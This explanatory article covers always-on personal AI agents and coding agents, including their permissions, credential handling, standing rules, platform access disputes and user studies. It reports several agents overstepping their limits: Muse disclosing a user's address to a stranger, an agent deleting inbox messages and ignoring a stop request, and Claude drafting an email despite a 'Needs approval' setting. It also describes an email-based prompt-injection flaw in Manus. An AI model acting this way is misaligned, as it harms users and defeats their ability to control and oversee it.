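# Always-on personal AI agents and agent-first developer platforms: delegated autonomy, permissions and oversight

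## What always-on agents do and what users delegate to them

An always-on agent is an AI agent that keeps working between conversations and can start tasks without a new request. The user connects it to email, a calendar, shopping accounts or a whole computer and tells it what they want. The best-known examples for the general public are Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, both released in September 2026. Programmers have used similar tools for longer. On agent-first developer platforms, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, agents write and run code while the programmer directs them and reviews their work.

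An always-on agent is useful because nobody has to watch it, but many of the ways of keeping it in check depend on somebody watching. Users set limits beforehand, answer requests for approval, and read records afterwards. Only some of this supervision changes what the agent does, and identifying which requires some knowledge of how an agent works.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as an AI model that directs its own processes and tool use, deciding how to reach a goal instead of following a fixed script. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after it answers, an agent plans a step, takes it, observes the result and adjusts the plan, repeating this cycle until it finishes the task or needs something from the user.

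In an example from Anthropic, a user asks Claude, the company's model, to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude plans to transcribe each photo, extract the amount and vendor, categorise the expense and submit it through the employer's system. The system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude has no information about the cap or what other rules might apply, so it asks whether it should fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. The user agrees, and Claude adjusts its plan to the policy and continues. The user makes one request and answers one question, and the agent makes every other decision.

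Such an agent has four parts. The model supplies the reasoning. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails around the model, such as a rule to flag any expense over a hundred dollars. Tools are the services the agent can use. Without access to the expense software, for example, Claude can read a receipt but cannot file it. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files, websites and systems it can reach from there. An agent on a corporate laptop inside a company network can reach different data from one on a personal phone.

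A user or a company can place a limit in any of these parts, but some limits are firmer than others. For example, a rule that no expense is filed without the user's confirmation can be written in the harness's instructions, where it works only as long as the model reads it correctly and follows it. The rule is firmer if the expense tool cannot file anything until the user presses a button, because it then holds whatever the model does. A permission, in the strict sense, is a limit of this firmer kind, set by what the surrounding software lets an agent do.

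### Who sets the alarm and who sets the task list

Companies use the term "background agent" for quite different things. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI*, an analysis of source code that OpenAI has published, sorts them by who decides when the agent next acts and who decides what it does then.

| Arrangement | Who sets the alarm | Who sets the task list | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled task | The person | The person | Codex Automations, Claude Code's "loop" command, Perplexity Tasks |
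| Run until a goal is met | The agent, at its own pace | The person, who draws the finish line | The "goal" commands in Codex and Claude Code |
| Self-waking agent | The agent | The agent, within a boundary | Codex's persistent mode |

With a scheduled task, the user wrote the instruction and chose the hour, so a surprise usually means that circumstances changed in between. Someone who sets a goal knows where the work should end, though not the route or the number of steps. With a self-waking agent the user knows neither the hour nor the task, and has fixed only what the agent may not do. (A few routines wake without a person but can do only one job. One in Claude Code's leaked source code starts every 24 hours, once five sessions have accumulated, and consolidates the agent's memories.)

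Persistent mode in OpenAI's Codex is the clearest example of a self-waking agent because its instructions are public. OpenAI merged them into Codex's open-source repository in late August 2026. They tell the agent to look for useful follow-up work after it completes a task, even if the user has made no new request. Before each sleep, the agent records its goal, recent status, completion criteria and next check time. It wakes every one to three minutes during active work and less often when progress is slow. In the analysis's constructed example, Codex repairs an unreliable software test, then keeps waking to see whether the repair passes the project's automatic checks. When a check fails, it reads the logs, attributes the failure to a network fault and waits. Once everything passes, it reports back and asks whether it should fix two similar problems it noticed in the same file.

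The agent asks because its instructions include the line "Persistence does not broaden that scope," meaning that running for longer gives it no new authority. But the line is part of a prompt, so it restrains the agent only if the model correctly judges where the scope ends. Because the agent wakes every one to three minutes, the model may have to make that judgement 20 to 60 times an hour. At the start of September 2026, OpenAI had not enabled the mode for any user, and its spokesperson said it had no plans to roll it out in the near term.

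Models may not be ready to decide both when to wake and what to work on. ProAgentBench, an academic test that the same analysis cites, used more than 28,000 real-world events to test whether models could judge when to step in and help. The best accuracy was 64.4%. OpenAI retired ChatGPT Pulse, which wrote a personal briefing each morning, in June 2026 after nine months. It had kept returning to matters that users had settled weeks before, and had failed to alert them when it should have. Badly timed help is mostly a nuisance, and neither case measures harmful actions. The open-source project LoopX and Google's Gemini Managed Agents avoid the problem by using ordinary deterministic code to wake the model and assign its tasks, so the model only does the work.

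Muse and Dots, which came out shortly after that analysis, give the agent part of both decisions. In a demonstration described in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026), a Dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and, without being asked, suggests two food deliveries with prices. The user picks one, and the Dot prepares the order and waits for approval before placing it. OpenAI restricts unsolicited research to read-only tools, which cannot send messages, alter connected apps or control a browser (TechSpot, *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, 2026). A Dot may therefore decide when to look and what to look for, but acting on what it finds has to pass separate checks. Anthropic has gone partway in the same direction with a workplace agent, which *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* describes as reading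 all the messages in a team's channel. It can open an investigation that no one requested, using the tools and permissions the team has configured.

In *Avatar Intelligence*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a four-level scale and judge that Muse, Dots and two similar products, Grok Bot and Cue, are moving from the second level to the third. At the first level, the agent automates parts of a job and the person is involved in every decision. At the second, "human-in-the-loop", the agent runs longer workflows and the person steers the key decisions. At the third, "human-on-the-loop", the agent also takes the routine decisions and the person steps in at a few checkpoints. At the fourth, the person only audits afterwards, settles disputes and changes policy.

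The same paper proposes scoring such agents as AOI = U − λP. U is the value the agent delivers minus its running costs, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. P is the burden of oversight on the person, including time spent and the number of interventions, and λ sets how heavily that burden counts. Subtracting this burden makes sense because an agent that needs constant checking saves little work. But a user who approves everything unread has a lower P than one who reads each request, so the agent scores higher unless the errors that careful reading would have caught reduce U. Whether they do has to be determined empirically.

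### The products and what people hand over

Meta announced Muse on 8 September 2026, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported. It runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with a browser, a file system and a terminal. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it keeps working after the user closes the app and returns to the user when something changes or it needs approval, for example before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Most people can use it free; TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* lists paid plans at $20 and $100 a month.

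OpenAI presented Dots on 29 September. Each Dot works on a separate computer in the cloud, with a browser of its own, and users can link it to any of over 4,000 apps. At first, individuals needed the $100-a-month Pro plan and could not use Dots in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland. On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to its $20 Plus plan and to those European markets, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Plus subscribers in the US can also have purchases completed inside ChatGPT if they approve them, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*.

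Anthropic followed on 21 October with Claude Duet, a preview that US subscribers can join through a waiting list. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has broad access to the user's computer. The software company Tessl says OpenClaw showed both what such access makes possible and the risks, including leaked credentials and flaws that let outsiders control the agent.

For programming, Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview in February 2025, OpenAI launched Codex in May, and Google added Antigravity, an environment for directing several agents, in November.

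OpenAI's own test of everyday performance, LifeVal, includes booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. Meta's examples are selling a car and lowering a bill, both of which involve negotiating with someone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes morning briefs, meeting schedules and sales forecasts for professionals and small business owners. TechSpot reports OpenAI's account of a tester whose Dot noticed that an invoice had never gone out, drew it up and, with his approval, sent it. These examples all come from vendors, so they show what the companies hope people will delegate, which may differ from what people actually do. Other businesses can also limit what agents do. Amazon has blocked Muse's attempts to shop there, arguing that the agent failed to identify itself properly.

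### Why coding agents serve as evidence

Much of the measured evidence about supervising agents comes from programming tools, which have been in use for longer. It applies to other agents partly because the underlying software is the same. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, brings Claude Code's abilities to other kinds of task, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Duet and Claude Code use the same automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks proposed actions in the user's place. A weakness found in that reviewer on one product is therefore a reason to check for it on the other. Error rates may well differ, because a reviewer that judges computer commands well could be worse at judging emails.

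Anthropic reports that users interrupt Claude only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude checks in with them roughly twice as often. The agent therefore initiates most of the additional supervision on complex tasks. This matters for every product here, because an agent that doesn't notice it is unsure won't ask the user.

The comparison is weakest where the users differ. A programmer can read an agent's code and often has automatic tests that show whether it works. Meta says Muse requires no technical experience, and no test shows whether an email was tactful or the price of a car was fair. Even the early experience with Dots comes from an unusual group. OpenAI refined the product with Pro subscribers, whom it described to reporters as "the power user audience", and the people who joined in the December expansion may supervise it quite differently.

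Some mistakes are also easier to repair than others. Programmers can restore earlier versions of their code, but nobody can unsend a message that a stranger has read. TechSpot reports that Muse told someone on Facebook Marketplace where its user lived, without the user's permission, and invited that person over. Whether someone can reverse an action matters more than which kind of product took it, since a coding agent that deletes a live database can do permanent damage, while a personal agent that misfiles a document does very little.

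### Permissions, approvals and oversight

Users encounter permissions mostly through connectors, the links that let an agent read or act in an outside service. Permission to read is separate from permission to act. Anthropic's connector for Microsoft 365 could only search and read until July 2026, when the company added tools to send email and change calendar events, which an organisation's administrators have to switch on. How the agent signs in to each service is another choice. Within a service, a user might always allow Claude to read the calendar, require approval before it sends an invitation, and block everything else. Settings like these are standing rules, set in advance, that allow a type of action, forbid it or require the agent to ask first.

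A sandbox is a closed-off workspace that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. The cloud computers of Muse and Dots provide part of this isolation by keeping the agent off the user's own machine, although a user can also give a Dot access to a laptop. A sandbox protects less once connectors are in place, because an agent with no access to the user's disk can still use a connector to email the user's employer.

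An approval prompt asks the user to allow one action before it runs. xAI, the company behind Grok Bot, lets users choose "allow once", "always allow" or "deny". "Always allow" can save a matching rule, so a user who chooses it may not get to judge similar actions later. According to xAI's guidance, approval does not reverse completed work. Prompts also become less effective if people stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

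Oversight is broader than any of these and includes every means by which a person can learn what an agent is doing and change it, such as logs, live views and the power to stop the agent or undo its work. It is effective when the outcome would have been different without the person's involvement. A permission set in advance can therefore be effective while the user is asleep, but an approval prompt has no effect if the user would have accepted it whatever it contained.

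### Three ways delegation goes wrong

The agent may misread its instructions, or it may overreach, which means going beyond what the user asked for or authorised with no attacker involved. The Marketplace incident is an example of overreach. Greater persistence can make overreach more likely. When OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026, its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised actions.

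Someone other than the user may take control of the agent. The simplest way is prompt injection, in which an email or web page contains hidden instructions that the agent follows as if they came from its user.

An agent can also make an ordinary error that nobody notices in time. Chatbots often make such errors, but a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it. An always-on agent may have acted on the error hours before anyone looks, and may have based later steps on the result. A user who reads the log at eight in the morning can restore a file that the agent changed at midnight, but if the agent sent a customer the wrong price and the customer accepted, the user has to negotiate with the customer.

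## Deciding which accounts and credentials the agent gets

Users can limit what an agent can reach even if they don't watch it work. An agent with no access to a bank account can't move money in it, even if it misunderstands an instruction or reads a hostile email. Users rarely have to choose between full access and none, though. An agent might reach the same service through a connector, a saved password, a browser that is already signed in, or an account in its own name, and each option requires a different amount of supervision later.

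### Connectors

When a user sets up a connector, the outside service usually shows what the agent's software is requesting, such as permission to read calendar events, and if the user agrees, issues a token that works only for the listed actions. The agent never handles the password, and the service itself refuses any other action, even if the model attempts it. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* advises using a connected app instead of the browser wherever the app supports the task. An agent using a browser signed in to the same service can do nearly everything the user can.

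Even read-only access to an email inbox can expose a user's other accounts, because companies send password-reset links and security codes there. OpenAI's optional Advanced Account Security for ChatGPT turns off account recovery by email and text message, because an attacker who has taken over someone's mailbox could use it to get into their ChatGPT account. An agent that reads the mailbox sees the same messages as that attacker would, so connecting email calls for more caution than connecting a calendar.

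An agent with read-only access can still disclose information. According to OpenAI's guidance on connected apps, ChatGPT may use information from the conversation to write a search query when web search is available, although some connected sources restrict this.

### How a Dot signs in to a website

Many websites have no connector, so the agent has to use them as a person would, with a browser and a login. A Dot's cloud browser shares no cookies, saved passwords or open sessions with the browser on the user's own device, so at first it is signed in to nothing. OpenAI's help page and Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a guide that draws on OpenAI's documentation for Dots, describe the following steps:

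1. The Dot asks to open the site. By default it needs permission for each new website. A user can choose "Auto approve", which lets ChatGPT check the address and ask only if something looks unsafe, or "Always allow", which OpenAI does not recommend. Users can also allow or block individual sites.
2. At the sign-in page the Dot pauses. A separate model checks the request, and the place where the login would go, for signs of phishing.
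3. The user sees the web address and a preview of the form, and can inspect the live page.
4. The user types the login into a secure form or, since 2 December 2026, picks a saved one from ChatGPT Password Manager, a connected 1Password vault or the phone's own password manager. If the site wants a security code, the user may have to enter that as well.
5. A login typed into the form goes straight to the cloud browser. OpenAI says that the model does not see it and that ChatGPT does not store it. OpenAI also says that the model does not see a password supplied by 1Password.
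6. The Dot continues with the task and stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires.

Before the login, the user has to judge whether this is the right website, which most people can do. The approval lets an attentive user stop the Dot at a fake bank page, but the user can't learn from it what the Dot will do in the account next week.

After the user logs in, a website gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with every later request in place of the password. The website decides how long the cookie works. A bank may end the session after a few idle minutes, while a shop may keep it open for months. As Notebookcheck points out, such a cookie is enough to enter the account without the password or the second factor, and it now sits on a machine the user cannot see.

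If someone signs a Dot in to their electricity supplier in December to compare tariffs, and the session lasts until March, the Dot could open the account again in February for an unrelated errand. It could see their home address and payment history, and they would get no new sign-in request, even though they signed it in only to compare tariffs.

OpenAI puts separate checks on what a signed-in Dot may do. A Dot with permission to open a site still needs confirmation before making a payment or booking, and users have to take over the browser for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money. These checks apply to actions with consequences, so they do little to limit what the Dot reads while signed in.

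To end a session early, the user clears that site's cookies in the cloud browser's settings. Disconnecting 1Password, which is a separate setting, stops the agent from getting logins from the vault, but the user also needs to clear the cookies from earlier sign-ins. Xcelcor found no instructions for removing a login from ChatGPT Password Manager and no list of the websites where saved logins work.

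The cloud browser starts with no accounts. For tasks that need a person's existing browser profile, OpenAI offers a Chrome extension that can use that profile's cookies, open tabs and signed-in sessions. This saves a good deal of setup, but it may also give the agent access to accounts the user signed in to long ago and has forgotten.

### What hiding the password achieves

Meta takes a similar approach with Muse. A background program called Sentinel keeps passwords away from the model, according to *个人AI大发布时代来了，我们真的需要Muse吗？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. In July 2026, 1Password introduced a comparable arrangement for Anthropic's Claude that also covers one-time codes.

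In all three cases, ordinary software handles the password and the model receives only a signed-in session. A malicious web page cannot trick the model into revealing a password it never received. This matters because a stolen password works until the owner changes it, and people often use the same one elsewhere. This does not protect passwords that users paste into the chat or leave in a document, and OpenAI tells users never to paste one into the chat.

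An agent can misuse an account without knowing its password, however. Vargas (2026), in *1Password lets Claude inside your accounts without handing over the keys*, notes that the protection ends after login, once the AI is operating inside the account. Hiding the password therefore doesn't prevent overreach, which usually happens in accounts the user has given the agent access to. The claim that an agent "never sees your password" doesn't mean the account is safe, though people may reasonably take it that way.

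### Payment wallets and an identity of the agent's own

In November 2026 OpenAI added Wallet to ChatGPT. Bonk (2026) reported in *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* that it lets the company's agents make purchases on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help index, users add a card, approve purchases and manage their saved cards there. The main protection is the user's approval, which works only if they read what they approve. Keeping a card out of Wallet does not necessarily keep it from the agent, because many shops store their customers' cards, and an agent signed in to such a shop may be able to pay with the stored card.

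Cue, which Manus released on 28 September 2026, gives each agent its own email address, phone number, wallet and computer, and lets the agent pay within a budget the user sets. If the wallet enforces the budget, the user knows in advance the most they can lose, and that limit does not depend on anyone reading a prompt. Someone using another agent could get a similar effect with a prepaid card.

Manus did not want its agent to always have to act through the user's accounts. An agent with its own mailbox exposes less of the user's private life because it sees the messages sent to that mailbox, not the user's past correspondence. But many errands involve accounts the user already has. The agent cannot change a flight the user booked, for example, unless the user also gives it access to the booking. 爱范儿 adds that giving an AI agent real means of communication and payment raises new questions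 of security and liability.

Giving the agent its own mailbox also gives strangers a way to reach it. Four days before Cue's release, security researchers at Salt Labs disclosed a flaw in Manus's platform. An attacker could use an email with hidden instructions to run code in the victim's Manus workspace and access the credentials for connected services. The disclosure concerned the wider platform, and 爱范儿 does not report the same flaw in Cue. Still, the flaw shows that a separate identity protects the user's accounts only if their credentials are not stored in the agent's workspace.

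### What the agent remembers

Users can disconnect an account, but they have less control over what the agent has learned from it. A Dot and ChatGPT share memories, and Xcelcor found that OpenAI tells users they "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories". Turning off ChatGPT's Memory setting stops the sharing but does not delete the memories the Dot already has.

This makes access harder to take back than it appears in the settings. A user who disconnects their email on Friday stops the Dot from reading new messages, but if the Dot picked up something about a medical appointment on Thursday, it may still know about it, and the user can't see its memories to check. OpenAI says some sensitive sources and connected content can block new memories, but the user can't confirm that either. The user can delete the whole Dot, but that removes far more than one unwanted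 memory.

A Dot may also act for months on a mistaken memory, such as an old address or a preference that its user has dropped. The Activity view, which OpenAI added on 2 December, lists the steps of each task, so the user may notice the results, but they can't correct the memory directly as they could a setting. Because nobody can remove individual memories later, it's better to decide what a Dot should know before connecting the account.

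On personal plans, a separate setting, "Improve the model for everyone", controls whether OpenAI may train its models on the actions a Dot takes and data from connected apps. Users can switch it off. OpenAI does not train on data from business workspaces by default.

### How OpenAI runs persistent agents itself

OpenAI also runs persistent agents internally. In a post for developers about securing agents like OpenClaw, it lists the parts of its setup as trusted control-plane services, Codex's sandbox, automatic review, agent identity and observability.

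A control plane is the part of a system that administers the rest, for example by issuing credentials and starting or stopping programs. If it is separate from the agent, the agent cannot loosen its own limits. The sandbox confines the agent's work, and the automatic review, which a later section examines, judges proposed actions. Observability means keeping logs and measurements that let staff work out what an agent did. An agent with its own identity appears in the company's systems under its own name, so administrators can give it fewer rights than the employee it works for, cut it off without locking that employee out, and tell from the records which of the two did what.

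Household users get some of this. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a protected workspace for each Dot and a separate check before it acts, and the Activity view is a simple log. But household users mostly lack a separate identity for the agent. When a Dot signs in to the electricity supplier with its user's login, the supplier sees the customer's account in use, so its records may not help in a later dispute over who changed the tariff.

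Home users also have no administrator whose job is to read the log. OpenAI's help index describes controls that let a company block ChatGPT from emails with certain confidentiality labels, or limit it to particular shared drives and Teams groups. A family would have to sort its mail by hand to get the same result.

A careful user can reproduce part of the arrangement by opening a second email address for the agent and forwarding only the messages it needs, or by sharing one calendar with it instead of the whole account. It also makes sense to protect the ChatGPT account, because anyone who gets into it may be able to direct a Dot that is already signed in elsewhere. Advanced Account Security shortens sign-in sessions, alerts the user to new logins and shows which devices are signed in. However, it also prevents OpenAI's support staff from helping a user who loses every means of recovery.

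### Whether the website has to let the agent in

A user's consent is not enough to give an agent access to an account, because the website that hosts the account can block the agent. When Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant in September 2026, it cited security, privacy and transparency. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon had earlier asked Meta to remove its site from the assistant entirely. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

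Amazon had already had this dispute with Perplexity, an AI start-up whose Comet browser can shop for its users. Amazon asked Perplexity to stop the agent purchases around late 2024, and Perplexity agreed but later resumed them. By early November 2025 Amazon had sent a cease-and-desist letter, which Perplexity called "bullying", according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). Amazon then sued Perplexity.

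Amazon's conditions of use require an agent to declare itself in the user-agent string, the text a browser sends to identify itself to a website. ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements* records that an agent also must not imitate human behaviour or get around the puzzles that sites use to keep out automated visitors. Amazon compares agents to delivery and travel intermediaries, which tell a business whom they are acting for. Disclosure also helps shops catch thieves who use stolen logins, because shops look for unusual behaviour and an undeclared agent makes those signs harder to interpret.

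The blog Educated Guesswork separates Amazon's complaint against Perplexity into three issues. The first is that security flaws in Comet could harm the user. That danger is real, but users may choose to accept some risk to themselves, and it is less clear that a shop should decide for them. The second is that customers miss the benefits of Amazon's personalised shopping experience. This is the weakest reason to block an agent, since a customer who sends one has presumably decided to do without those benefits. The third, that Comet presents itself as the Chrome browser, is the most persuasive and also the easiest to fix, because an agent's maker can change how the software identifies itself.

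But identifying itself would not get an agent into a customer's account. The law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms also confine agents to the public parts of the site. An agent that identified itself could look at products but could not buy anything from its user's account, which gives agent makers a reason not to disclose their agents. The two sides therefore disagree about access as well as disclosure, since Amazon wants to decide whether an agent may use a customer's account at all.

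Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, so if a customer may log in, compare prices and place an order, software acting on the customer's instructions may do the same. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* adds that Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and that critics fear rules like Amazon's will protect Rufus from competition. Amazon could be using the block to keep out both unsafe software and a rival.

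*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defends a more limited version of Perplexity's position. It defines a delegation right as an account holder's authority to use their existing privileges through an automated proxy. The user must be able to revoke that authority, and the proxy must act as the user's representative and never do more than the user could. The right covers only how someone uses an account, so it doesn't permit scraping a site or defeating its security. It would also offer little to an agent like Cue's that opened an account in its own name, because there would be no existing privileges for the agent to use.

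In their economic model, the choice matters beyond any one purchase because it affects investment. The user, the agent's maker and the platform all invest before they know the final terms. They then divide the gains by Shapley bargaining, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join. Suppose the agent's maker can spend $1.20 on an improvement worth $3. If the platform can veto the agent, the improvement is worth nothing until all three agree, so each receives $1 and the maker loses money. If users have a protected right to delegate, the user and the maker can realise the $3 without the platform's consent and receive $1.50 each, which gives the maker a reason to invest.

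If agents had an unconditional right of access, their makers would spend too little on preventing harm, because they do not bear all of it when their software overloads a site or exposes other people's data. Zhang and Xu propose certification as a compromise. A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but it could refuse an agent that failed requirements such as explicit authorisation, revocability and auditable records. Amazon could then probably still block an agent that disguised itself, but would struggle to justify keeping every honest agent out of customers' accounts.

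The case for certification depends on the setting. Zhang and Xu find platform control more attractive where other people's privacy is mainly at stake, as on a social network. Their simulations illustrate the model and do not estimate what would happen at Amazon. Certification also needs someone to set the standard and check agents against it. A platform that wrote the standard could use it to exclude rivals.

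In March 2026 a US court found that Comet may have violated state and federal law by entering Amazon accounts without authorisation. The finding weakens the argument that agents inherit their users' permissions, because Comet was acting at its users' direction. It is not a final ruling that Perplexity broke the law, and it does not settle the legal position of Muse or Dots. OpenAI tells users that each website ultimately decides whether to admit its cloud browser, and it gives site operators instructions for letting the browser in. If a site refuses, OpenAI advises users to try another site or open the page in their own browser.

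## Writing standing rules for what the agent may do alone

Once an agent has access to an account, its user has to decide what it may do there without asking first. If the user had to approve every action, an agent working overnight would spend most of the night waiting. Standing rules let the user make some of these decisions in advance, but they help overnight only if they settle whether the agent may act and don't rely on the agent's own model to obey them.

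### Allow, ask and forbid

Each standing rule sets a type of action to "allow", "ask" or "forbid". The system also needs a way to handle actions that match several rules or none. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a prototype that applies the strictest matching rule and asks the user about any action that no rule covers.

A rule typed into the chat is only an instruction, and the model might not follow it. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

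Rules that software enforces are firmer, but many still depend partly on a model. Software can check the amount of a payment or the address on an email by itself. A rule such as "never delete anything" is harder to enforce, because the software must know which of the agent's tools can delete things. Yan's prototype uses a separate language model to classify each tool by what it can do, based on the tool's name and description. Ordinary software then applies the user's rule.

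When Yan simulated "never" rules, this arrangement failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the misses only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. The test set deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the error rate may be lower in everyday use. But none of the tools had a misleading description, as a malicious one might. Yan concludes that the sorting is too unreliable to serve as a security boundary on its own.

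### What a Dot does before its user writes any rules

OpenAI gives each Dot a set of defaults that mostly fit the same scheme.

| Type of action | Default |
|---|---|
| Research that nobody requested | Allow, with read-only tools |
| Opening a new website | Ask |
| Making a payment or booking | Ask |
| Changing a password or transferring money | The user has to do it |

The last default is stricter than "ask", because approval is not enough, but less strict than "forbid", since the task can still continue afterwards.

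OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that finds a $300 price drop on a television its user bought a few weeks ago. The Dot checks the shop's price-match policy on its own, but requests a refund only after the user approves. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* similarly distinguishes letting an AI find a better internet deal from letting it sign up with a new provider.

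According to Xcelcor, OpenAI says it designed the Dot to ask before making a payment or booking. The software could enforce this rule, or the model could just be trained to follow it. If the rule relies on training alone, a hostile web page might persuade the model that it doesn't need to ask. OpenAI's separate check before a Dot acts may catch some of these cases.

Users can add their own preferences through a feature that OpenAI calls Custom Rules. For example, they can require approval for certain actions (Foroudian, *Dots*, 2026). Custom Rules are most useful for actions that cost nothing, which the default for payments does not cover. A user may care far more about a Dot declining a meeting or telling a landlord that the user will leave in March than about a $10 purchase.

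A user can get some idea of how firm a rule is by forbidding something harmless, such as adding a calendar event, and then asking the agent to do it. If the event appears, the software isn't enforcing the rule. A refusal is less conclusive, because a model that was only following an instruction would usually refuse too.

### Research systems and commercial products

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 systems that let each user set permissions, most of them academic proposals, and tried out five commercial agents. They focus on individual users because one policy rarely suits everybody. For example, a company could stop its agent from sending passport details to any website except recognised airlines. That rule would be too strict for a customer who books through a specialist travel service and too lax for one who never wants the details shared.

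Their taxonomy follows a permission through three stages:

- **Specification** is how the user expresses the rule. Some systems accept plain language, some offer fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never", and one lets users write program code.
- **Derivation** is how the system turns the user's input into the rule it will apply. It may use the input exactly as given, translate it with ordinary software or have an AI model interpret it. Some systems ask for no rule at all and predict one from the user's request.
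- **Enforcement** is how the system checks actions while the agent works. Ordinary code, another AI model or the user may do the checking. In the weakest designs nobody does, and the agent complies as best it can.

A user can lose control at any stage. Rules are easiest to write as plain sentences, but if a model translates them, the system's version may differ from what the user meant. Even an accurate translation protects the user only if the system reliably enforces it.

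Of the 21 systems, twelve reduce the effort of writing rules, eleven express the rules in a mathematically precise form, and twelve enforce them deterministically, meaning no AI model decides whether an action complies. No system fully achieves all three. Deterministic enforcement includes designs that stop and ask the user about each action, so it can still depend on how carefully the user answers.

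The research systems are weaker at letting users revise permissions. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after setting it, and two of those allow this only between sessions.

The commercial agents showed roughly the opposite pattern. Michael and Roesner tested Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex and two modes of ChatGPT in May and June 2026. Most let users adjust permissions over time, but usually enforced them through either frequent prompts or an AI reviewer that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail there freely, although the ordinary chat needed permission for the same access.

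Permission labels could also mislead users. Claude's chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. It once created an email draft without asking even though "Needs approval" was selected, and a technical log recorded that the action required no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. They found no way to turn this behaviour off except by removing access to the tool. The setting had appeared to guarantee that Claude would ask first, although an unsent draft does little harm.

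The tests took place before Meta released Muse and OpenAI released Dots, and the companies may have changed the products since. The results are still a good reason to check what a setting does before relying on its name.

### How people without a software background write rules

In August 2026, Yan tested whether rules help the people who write them. In the study, 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry each spent about 11 minutes supervising a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages and posting publicly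 that the user was travelling.

Participants worked under one of three designs. One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, an AI model let eight actions run automatically and referred the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically, and none of them was an overreach action.

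| Design | Participants | Average prompts | Average time, including writing rules | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| AI model refers some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| User's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment for the actions and their order, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the AI model, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time over a single day. Nearly all necessary actions went ahead under every design.

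The rules stopped so little mainly because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for only 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. Of the 245 overreach actions proposed to this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants were asked about the other 199 and approved 133 of them.

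Coarse categories explain part of this. Forbidding all spending would have blocked the airport ride, while allowing it would have let the agent buy the lounge pass too. In total, "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions. But both actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked nothing necessary. Only 10 of the 35 chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". They could not know this when they set the rule, so it may have seemed sensible to keep the decision open.

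It is harder to explain why people who had written rules accepted two-thirds of the overreach prompts they saw, against 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Approval fatigue probably isn't the reason, because the people who saw the most prompts approved the smallest share. Some of the gap could arise because anyone who had chosen "never" did not see the prompt, which left a more willing group to answer it. But that can't account for the overall result, which also counts the automatic blocks. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already been careful, but the study was not designed to test that.

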